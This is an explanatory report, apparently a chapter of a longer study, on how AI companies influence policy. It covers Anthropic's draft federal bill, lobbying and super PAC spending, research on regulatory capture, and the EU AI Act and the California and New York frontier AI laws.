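Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted, such as Amodei's ideas about slowing development, which were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz answered that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it to be what the company is asking for.

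Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law. This is true, but California uses them to help define the dangers that developers must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. A high threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company that falls below it only avoids some disclosure requirements. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

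Anthropic had been more consistent on preemption than some of its critics suggested. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Cimino repeated that condition and said that some members of Congress would be reluctant to vote for a bill that left state laws alone. So Anthropic didn't break its word by including preemption. But a bill whose evaluators certify themselves is not very rigorous, and states would lose their own rules in exchange for it.

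Cimino defended the court order as a guard against abuse and compared it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz noted that under the workplace law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He likewise wants the government to take an AI model down first and the company to argue afterwards, because some AI disasters couldn't be undone. Officials who like Anthropic's comparison should check that the bill gives them the same power as the workplace law.

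Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, because a Commerce Department order had forced it to withdraw two models in June. In Hashim's view, "a capricious executive branch" has targeted the company, and the draft reflects its wish to protect itself. This explains the demanding court process and a clause that would stop other federal agencies from halting a frontier model on their own. But the bill might protect Anthropic less than it appears to. Cimino said the bill wouldn't replace the government's export controls or national security powers, so another order like June's, which restricted foreign access to the models, might still be possible.

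Fear of the government explains the weak rules for evaluators less well. A department that licenses evaluators could pressure them, so a nervous company might not want it to have that power. But Congress could have an independent body license them, and Amodei suggested in his June essay using private testers that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic dropped that safeguard when it turned the essay into a bill. A company can believe its warnings about AI's dangers and still let its lawyers and lobbyists write rules that are easy for it to follow, and for a legislator the effect is much the same as if the company were insincere.

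This is the clearest gap between what a chief executive said in public and what the company asked for in private. The change in the number of dangers is minor, and the court order could at least be defended honestly. The evaluators are the serious problem, because the rest of the bill depends on them. They would probably be the only outsiders able to see what happened inside a laboratory, so if they were lenient, the Commerce Department might never learn that it had grounds to go to court.

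Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the criticism, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would go much further. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI could be used to improve AI, and provide for slowing frontier AI development as a whole. This outline still has to be put into legal language, as the October draft was supposed to do for an essay by Amodei. The next draft will show whether the evaluators would need a licence.

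### Late reports and missed hearings

Governments depend on AI companies most for facts about the companies' own accidents. That autumn, Anthropic was late in reporting incidents that affected government websites, and OpenAI withdrew from a House hearing. Both events are relevant to whether officials can rely on these companies for information, though neither is the kind of broken promise that researchers can score.

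A company may report late because it didn't know what had happened, was still investigating, or hoped nobody would find out. To tell these apart, officials need to know when its staff first understood that the incident was serious. Anthropic's draft bill would give every large developer 15 days to report a serious incident. If Anthropic's staff knew the incident was serious for more than 15 days before the company reported it, Anthropic missed a deadline it was asking Congress to impose on its competitors. Lateness alone is weak evidence of bad faith, since a company determined to hide an incident wouldn't have reported it at all. Repeated lateness, or a report that came only after a journalist or an agency had started asking, would be much stronger evidence.

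OpenAI's withdrawal from the hearing is hard to reconcile with Altman's plea to the G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories like his, because a hearing lets legislators ask follow-up questions that an executive can avoid by writing an essay. A company may have an ordinary reason to withdraw, such as a clash of dates or a lawyer's advice during a court case, but it can still offer another date, send a different witness or answer questions in writing. If it does none of these, the committee can issue a subpoena, and should be more sceptical of anything the company volunteers on the same subject.

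## Through what channels does industry influence reach AI policy?

Anthropic showed its draft bill to members of Congress before the public knew the bill existed. Companies try to influence policy publicly through speeches and essays. They also reach officials through lobbyists, campaign money, private meetings, job offers, research grants and the press, and they have to disclose only some of this activity.

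### Two studies of the channels

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

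| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Influence over academia | Paying for research, or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about a product, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
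| Status | Officials' deference to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
| Influence over the media | Sponsored articles, shared events and personal ties | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would make AI rules too weak. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

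Most of the experts also did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Capture is hard to identify when people disagree about what the public interest is, and the experts named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. A law that protects innovation but somewhat weakens privacy could look like capture to one expert and good policy to another.

The numbers in the table show how many experts thought each channel was important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The results are also old for a fast-moving subject. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important, but AI companies and their investors have since put tens of millions of dollars into elections.

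Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for the channels in news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked every mechanism they saw. They found 249 instances, most often in the categories of public debate and evasion of the law. The argument that most often accompanied them, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

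The researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves because they dealt with capture, and 10 of those mentioned lobbying. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and only two of those mentioned lobbying. The higher rate in the first group partly reflects how the researchers chose the articles. The low rate in the Reuters reports doesn't show that lobbying is rare, because a reporter covering a summit has little reason to write about lobbyists.

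The two readers initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35, though they later settled their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms is also broad, and includes hyping a technology and complaining publicly that rules are unfair, which companies do whether or not they have influence over a regulator. The 249 instances are therefore examples of conduct that might help an industry capture a regulator, rather than confirmed cases of capture.

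Neither study measures how much capture occurs, and both research teams say so. Birhane and colleagues still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but their counts can't establish that it is one. The studies are more useful as lists of places to look for capture.

### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter. The second-quarter figures below come from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, published Issue One's figures for the first quarter.

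| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Together, these six companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about two for every three members of Congress. Issue One (2026) counted 111 working for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

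Spending rose again in the summer, but the size of the increase is less clear. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. The Albanian news site 24 Orë, in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), put it at nearly $6 million. POGO's percentage implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, while Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups must be counting differently, so their figures aren't comparable. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

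These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, so Meta's includes subjects that have little to do with frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* isolates AI better, reporting that Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The filings also miss a good deal, because a chief executive who sees a few senators a year doesn't normally have to register as a lobbyist, and federal reports leave out lobbying in the states.

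The amount a company spends on lobbying also doesn't indicate which policies it wants. Anthropic spent over 60% more than OpenAI in the first half of 2026 while asking for stricter rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

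Lobbying is very cheap for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, and their federal lobbying spending equalled about one dollar in every 8,000 of that. They could easily afford to spend ten times as much. An official assessing their influence should therefore look at what their lobbyists do as well as what they cost.

#### Doing an ally's work

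Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly a way to persuade legislators or trade money for their votes, lobbyists would gain more from meeting with undecided ones.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained the pattern in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Legislators care about more issues than they have time for. A lobbyist gives an allied legislator research, drafts, and intelligence about how other members will vote, all of which would otherwise take up staff time. This help doesn't change the legislator's opinions, but it lets them get more done on the lobbyist's issue.

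Suppose a senator's office has 60 hours a month to divide between an AI bill and a bill on rural hospitals, and gives each 30. A company then offers an hour of expert help for every hour the office spends on the AI bill. The office's 30 hours on that bill now produce 60 hours of work. The senator also has a reason to move time from the hospital bill to the AI bill, because each hour spent on the AI bill now produces twice as much work.

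Help like this can affect which bills advance without changing anyone's mind. If one legislator wants to require licences for AI evaluators and another doesn't, and a company drafts text only for the second, the second legislator's bill will probably be ready first. Anthropic's draft bill, which left out the licence requirement, fits this account if congressional offices asked for the draft, as the company said.

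POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Few congressional offices have staff who could assess the technical parts without outside help, and companies and other outside funders sometimes pay for such staff. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical expertise in an office sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because the experts favour industry, or because they can see which proposals wouldn't work.

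Safety groups, unions and universities also supply this kind of help, and bills would probably be worse if nobody with technical knowledge read them. The problem is that industry has far more lobbyists than these other groups. Wei and colleagues cite Cheng and Tanglis, who found that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

### Meetings, summits and jobs

*AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) described technology executives as having become fixtures on Capitol Hill by April 2026. They also attend international summits, and in September several went to the White House to discuss slowing AI development. Executives can settle things in such meetings that a lobbyist can't, because they can commit their company on the spot. Officials can also question them directly, which is harder to do when an executive publishes an essay.

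Outsiders usually learn little about these conversations. The European Commission at least registers its senior members' meetings with lobbyists. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Industry naturally has a large share of meetings about a law on companies' products, but it had about three times as many as everyone else combined.

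Companies also spend money on things a president cares about. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged donations for the new White House ballroom, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee. Issue One's Alix Fraser calls the arrangement "pay-to-play politics". The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic in June 2026, which would fit that description. But officials may have had different concerns about each company's models, and a single comparison can't show that a gift was the reason.

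People move between government and industry. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a Microsoft policy executive who had been a top aide to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of technology companies. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

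An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to treat it leniently, even if no company has offered one. A former official who joins a company also brings government contacts and knows which arguments work. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024, but some expected it to matter more once AI laws were in force. One said that the people who write the first rules will be in great demand because their interpretation of a single line could decide whether a company survives.

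Banning such moves would cut governments off from most of the people who have trained a frontier model. Shareholdings are easier to deal with, because officials can sell their shares and keep their expertise. Of the ten prominent cases of job-switching in Birhane and colleagues' articles, four involved officials who still owned a stake in a company while in office.

### Research and the press

Officials who distrust companies often turn to professors, many of whom depend on companies. Research on the largest models needs computing power that few universities can afford. One expert told Wei and colleagues that this pushes academics towards work useful to whoever owns the computers. Companies also pay for laboratories, doctoral students and conferences, and some researchers hold a university post while drawing a company salary.

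A company can benefit from academic research without changing any researcher's opinion, by finding academics who already agree with it and giving them grants, professorships and seats on advisory boards. The researchers stay honest, but those who agree with the company publish more and become better known. Hall and Deardorff describe much the same process in legislatures. A rule against biased research wouldn't prevent it.

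Sponsorship doesn't silence everybody. Birhane and colleagues name two AI ethics conferences that large technology companies help to pay for, and those conferences published both their study and Wei's. It is more useful to ask whether a company could choose the research question or stop the authors from publishing the answer than to ask whether any company paid.

One channel is the press. Barakat's 2024 analysis of *The New York Times*, as summarised by Birhane and colleagues, found that 67% of the quotes in its AI coverage came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. Articles tended to call industry representatives experts and the others sceptics. Tanner and Bryden found a similar pattern in 2023 across about 1,000 articles, where no civil society voice was among the 25 most-quoted people or organisations.

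The 67% is a share of quotes in a single newspaper, and it doesn't measure approval. A reporter may quote an executive to contradict them, and companies generate much of the news about AI, so they would appear often even in hostile coverage. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that some outlets are strongly against technology companies. The labels are more worrying than the percentage, because a reader who meets an "expert" and a "sceptic" will assume that the expert knows more, even though the sceptic may be a computer scientist and the expert may work in sales.

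### Adopting an outlook without a bargain

None of these channels requires an official to be corrupt. The hardest to detect is what social scientists call cultural capture, which can happen without a company asking for anything. Officials come to see a problem as the industry does because of the people they spend time with and the people they admire.

A regulator of frontier AI would be especially likely to adopt the industry's views. Its staff would have learned about AI at the companies or from their papers. They would measure danger with tests the companies had helped write, and would talk to company engineers every week but seldom to anyone harmed by a model. After some years, they might see every delay to a release as a harm that needed justifying, and take "safe" to mean a good test score. A rule against gifts wouldn't help, because they would hold these views sincerely.

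Technical detail adds to industry's influence. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Officials who can't check a figure can only accept it or look ignorant. The discussion also narrows to questions that engineers can answer, such as how to test a model for a particular danger. It moves away from questions such as how much danger is acceptable, on which the public has as much right to an opinion as engineers do.

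Executives' status adds to this influence. An interviewee from a European think tank said that some elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another expert described executives who dismiss outside critics as old and out of date. But nobody in the study thought AI regulators already identified with the industry, as some researchers believe financial regulators did before the 2008 crisis.

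An official who agrees with the industry may simply have learned something from it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Chalfant that governments are so far behind that they "often don't know what questions to ask". They can hardly catch up without listening to the companies, and the forecast that von der Leyen borrowed from AI executives has mostly held up. The problem in such a case is that the official can't say where the view came from or what evidence would change it.

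### Companies on opposite sides

AI companies do not all want the same policies, and since 2025 they and their backers have funded opposing sides in elections. They do this mostly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, campaigns against strict AI rules and got much of its money from people connected with OpenAI, including an executive and investors. Public First supports candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic gave Public First's group, Public First Action, $40 million in two donations (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

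Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the election filings, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his results:

- The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in New York.
- Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and reported $34 million in cash.
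- Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.
- Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog group says broke the disclosure rules.

It is hard to judge super PACs by how many of their candidates win, because some would have won anyway. Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million between them on the midterms. As White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, they won all the safe races, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Supporting a safe candidate doesn't change who sits in Congress, although the winner may be grateful. The money may also work as a threat that election results don't capture, if other legislators see what happened in New York and decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble.

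The AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First itself has $40 million from Anthropic, so its description leaves out part of the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, also overstated the industry's opposition when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A good deal of it is on the other side, though some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic's real aim is to hold back its competitors.

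An expert consulted by Wei and colleagues said in 2024 that industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments tend to defer when a whole industry appears to agree. Companies that fund opposing campaigns have lost much of that advantage in the debate over how strict AI rules should be. Officials can use the split, since each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's proposals.

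But the split between the companies protects the public only on questions where they disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic would both accept federal law overriding state laws on frontier AI safety, so a state legislator who thinks states should keep their powers whatever Congress does can't expect either company to fund that argument.

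## Has industry influence changed AI rules?

AI companies have hired hundreds of lobbyists and funded both sides of an election campaign, but that doesn't show how much they changed the rules. Measuring their influence would require comparing the rules governments adopted with the rules they would have adopted without the companies' efforts. Nobody can observe those hypothetical rules, so researchers and journalists infer them from dates, drafts and other documents, and can easily overstate the companies' influence.

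### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that observers diagnose capture far too readily. By their stricter standard, anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

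A rule doesn't meet this test just because it matches a company's request. Officials may have reached the same view independently or made a mistake, or the rule may serve the public and also suit the company.

Even documents that seem to show an industry capturing its regulator can be weak evidence of it. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney expected. They think the best-documented American case of capture is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler criticised for keeping out new carriers.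 Even there, they find the evidence of the airlines' role incomplete.

The public interest is especially hard to define in AI policy. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that existing laws can serve as a measure of it, so that capture means shifting a policy away from the law's purpose. This works when an agency enforces a settled law badly, but not when companies are lobbying over what the law should say, as they usually are with AI. The best substitute is the text legislators had before companies began lobbying to change it, but that text can be bad, and weakening it may then serve the public.

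There is also no agreement on how much influence counts as capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* asks whether a single slightly weakened rule would be enough. Carpenter and Moss instead describe degrees of capture. Suppose a safety law would bring the public $8 billion more in benefits than it costs, and lobbying cuts that to $5 billion. This is weak capture, because the public is still better off with the law than without it. If lobbying left the public $1 billion worse off than with no law, that would be strong capture, and only then would it make sense to scrap the law or start again.

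Capture can also mean weakening or removing rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They are quicker to suspect it when a regulator loosens rules than when elected legislators do, because voters can punish legislators.

### Do comments change rules?

American agencies write many of their rules through a procedure called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send in written comments, and the agency must consider them before issuing the final rule. Because all three are usually public, researchers can check whether changes to a rule followed requests for them.

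Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters didn't. The influence of business also grew with its share of the comments.

In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied the White House budget office's review of rules written by agencies, a less visible stage of rulemaking. Across more than 1,500 rules, they found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but found no such pattern for public interest groups.

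Businesses may succeed partly because they send in more useful material. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. When an agency changes a rule after reading the only detailed comment it received, readers can't tell from the final text whether it corrected a real error or heard only one side of an argument.

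Newer studies find less influence than older ones. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, and often cite well-resourced groups whose requests they reject. A company cited in the explanation of a rule therefore hasn't necessarily got anything it asked for.

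Fan and Yao (*Who Gets Heeded?*, 2026) looked at individual requirements, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, in EPA rules from 2010 to 2022. The agency revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. When they compared requirements within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Opposition didn't clearly matter either. The agency revised 62.3% of requirements that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter.

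Counting the revisions that follow a company's objections can overstate its influence. Suppose a company objects to 20 requirements and the agency revises 12 of them. At the EPA's ordinary revision rate of 51.5%, about ten of the 20 would have changed anyway. A revision that adopts the company's own wording is much better evidence of influence than a revision of any kind.

#### Comments on AI

Of the studies that deal with AI itself, Tran and colleagues conducted the largest. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and counted the sources each commenter cited. Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length. The first column of figures below applies their estimates to a comment of typical length.

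| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles, compared with business | Legal sources, compared with business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
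| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times | No clear difference |

Tran and colleagues found little support in the comments for some scholars' fear that companies gain control of regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence. Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation and were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

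The table understates industry's contribution because Tran and colleagues counted trade associations, which usually speak for companies, separately. The associations cited legal sources heavily, and that may matter more than the number of research papers they cited if agencies are as worried about lawsuits as Love believes. Citation counts also don't measure information. A developer's most valuable knowledge is about its own models, and it may have published nothing about them that it could cite. Tran and colleagues go too far when they call the low counts "clear evidence" that businesses act as advocates, because they didn't examine how commenters used their sources.

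They also couldn't test whether any of the comments influenced the final rules, since many of the 40 proceedings haven't produced a regulation. The best evidence that business comments change rules therefore comes from other industries, and the evidence on AI has to come from individual cases.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft Act. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and compared it with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

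| What OpenAI wanted in 2022 | Parliament's version, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by default | They didn't; "foundation models" got a separate, shorter list of duties |
| No high-risk label for systems just because their text or images could pass for human work | The amendment that would have done this was gone |
| Exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | An exemption covered systems that merely assist human decisions or have no material effect on them |

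Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The dates and the close match make this better evidence of influence than most. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's paper alone may have made little difference. ChatGPT's release also changed what legislators thought they were regulating. OpenAI had a reasonable case too, because the same model can draft a shopping list or rank job applicants, and only the second use is obviously high-risk.

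Parliament's version still needed national governments' agreement to become law, although Perrigo calls it the final text. Some of those governments wanted less regulation than Parliament did. President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as France's Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct.

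They lost that argument, and the law the EU adopted in 2024 requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-source developers got an exemption from some of the paperwork, but not for models in the most powerful class. Mistral's lobbyist was a former French minister, which makes industry influence a plausible explanation for France's position. But Macron may have wanted a French AI champion even without lobbying.

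Industry hadn't opposed the law outright. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 submissions to a 2020 Commission consultation, held before the law was drafted. Every type of group, including business, supported some mandatory requirements. Businesses worried less than other groups about AI's dangers and wanted laxer rules, especially in countries with strong AI industries. The disagreement was over how strict the Act would be, so its passage was not simply a defeat for business.

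#### The code and the delay

The Act left the details of the duties on general-purpose models to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies and others. Developers can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed after the Commission published it in July 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the companies didn't get everything they wanted, but one company's objection doesn't show that the code is strict.

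European companies outside the AI industry also complained. In 2023 more than 160 executives from firms such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). In July 2025 dozens of companies asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson refused within days, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

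Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives another reason for the delay, which is that the technical standards meant to turn the law's general requirements into practical steps for companies weren't ready. The Commission also faced pressure from the Trump administration, which objected to European regulation of American technology companies. Industry influence, the missing standards and American pressure could each have been enough to cause the delay. The Commission's first proposal tied the start date to the availability of standards, which suggests that the missing standards were more than a pretext.

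The proposal changed during negotiations, which is a reason not to judge industry's influence from a first version. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces each change.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Flexible, depending on when standards were ready | Fixed: December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
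| Companies' duty to support their staff's understanding of AI | Abolish it | Keep it in a softer form |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned |
| Extra time for existing systems to start marking AI-generated content | Six months | Four months |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | When necessary | Only when strictly necessary |

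Companies got a 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems, but Parliament and the national governments made several other parts stricter than the Commission had proposed. They also gave the EU's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine companies.

The delay didn't cover the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 staff as enforcement began in August 2026. The EU can also cut off a company's access to its market. Frontier developers kept their models out of the high-risk class, but they still face separate binding rules and a regulator that can enforce them.

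### California and New York

State legislators in California and New York each wrote a strict bill on frontier AI, and each state ended up with a milder law.

| Bill | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California: vetoed September 2024 | Write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation |
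| SB 53, California: signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York: as the legislature passed it, June 2025 | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; publish safety plans and report incidents | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation |
| RAISE Act, New York: as the governor and legislators agreed to amend it, December 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

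California's vetoed bill would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $500 million in computing power. The law that replaced it set the maximum at $1 million.

#### SB 1047 and SB 53

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic instead asked legislators to amend the bill, including by removing a new regulatory office and the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. In August legislators dropped the office and narrowed the power. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

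Few other cases show a company's part in a change so clearly, because Wiener, the legislator who made the change, confirmed the company's role. The amendments don't establish regulatory capture, since Wiener thought them reasonable and a new office might have been a poor use of money. They also had no legal effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did just as much harm. This explanation looks weaker now, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also concentrates on the largest models. The bills differ most clearly in the duties they place on developers and the penalties developers face. Newsom was evidently more willing to accept a law with lighter duties.

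That may have been the companies' doing, or it may have been Newsom's own judgement about an industry that employs many Californians and pays a lot of tax. Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from California had also opposed SB 1047, as had some prominent AI researchers. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, which emphasised transparency, gave him an independent reason to sign a disclosure law. He also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month of the veto, so he wasn't refusing to regulate the industry altogether.

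SB 53 is also a partial defeat for the companies that wanted no state law. OpenAI had argued since 2024 that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic, however, endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it.

#### The RAISE Act and Alex Bores

New York's law followed a similar path. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators make it much more like California's law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

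The text clearly shifted in the direction that industry wanted, but Hochul had other reasons for the change. Similar laws make compliance cheaper for companies that operate in both New York and California, which also benefits their customers. About eight days before she signed, Trump had ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, and modelling the law on California's perhaps made New York less likely to face a challenge alone. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

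The super PAC network Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. He was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The rival AI networks together spent $21.3 million for or against him, about 42% of their spending in that year's primaries.

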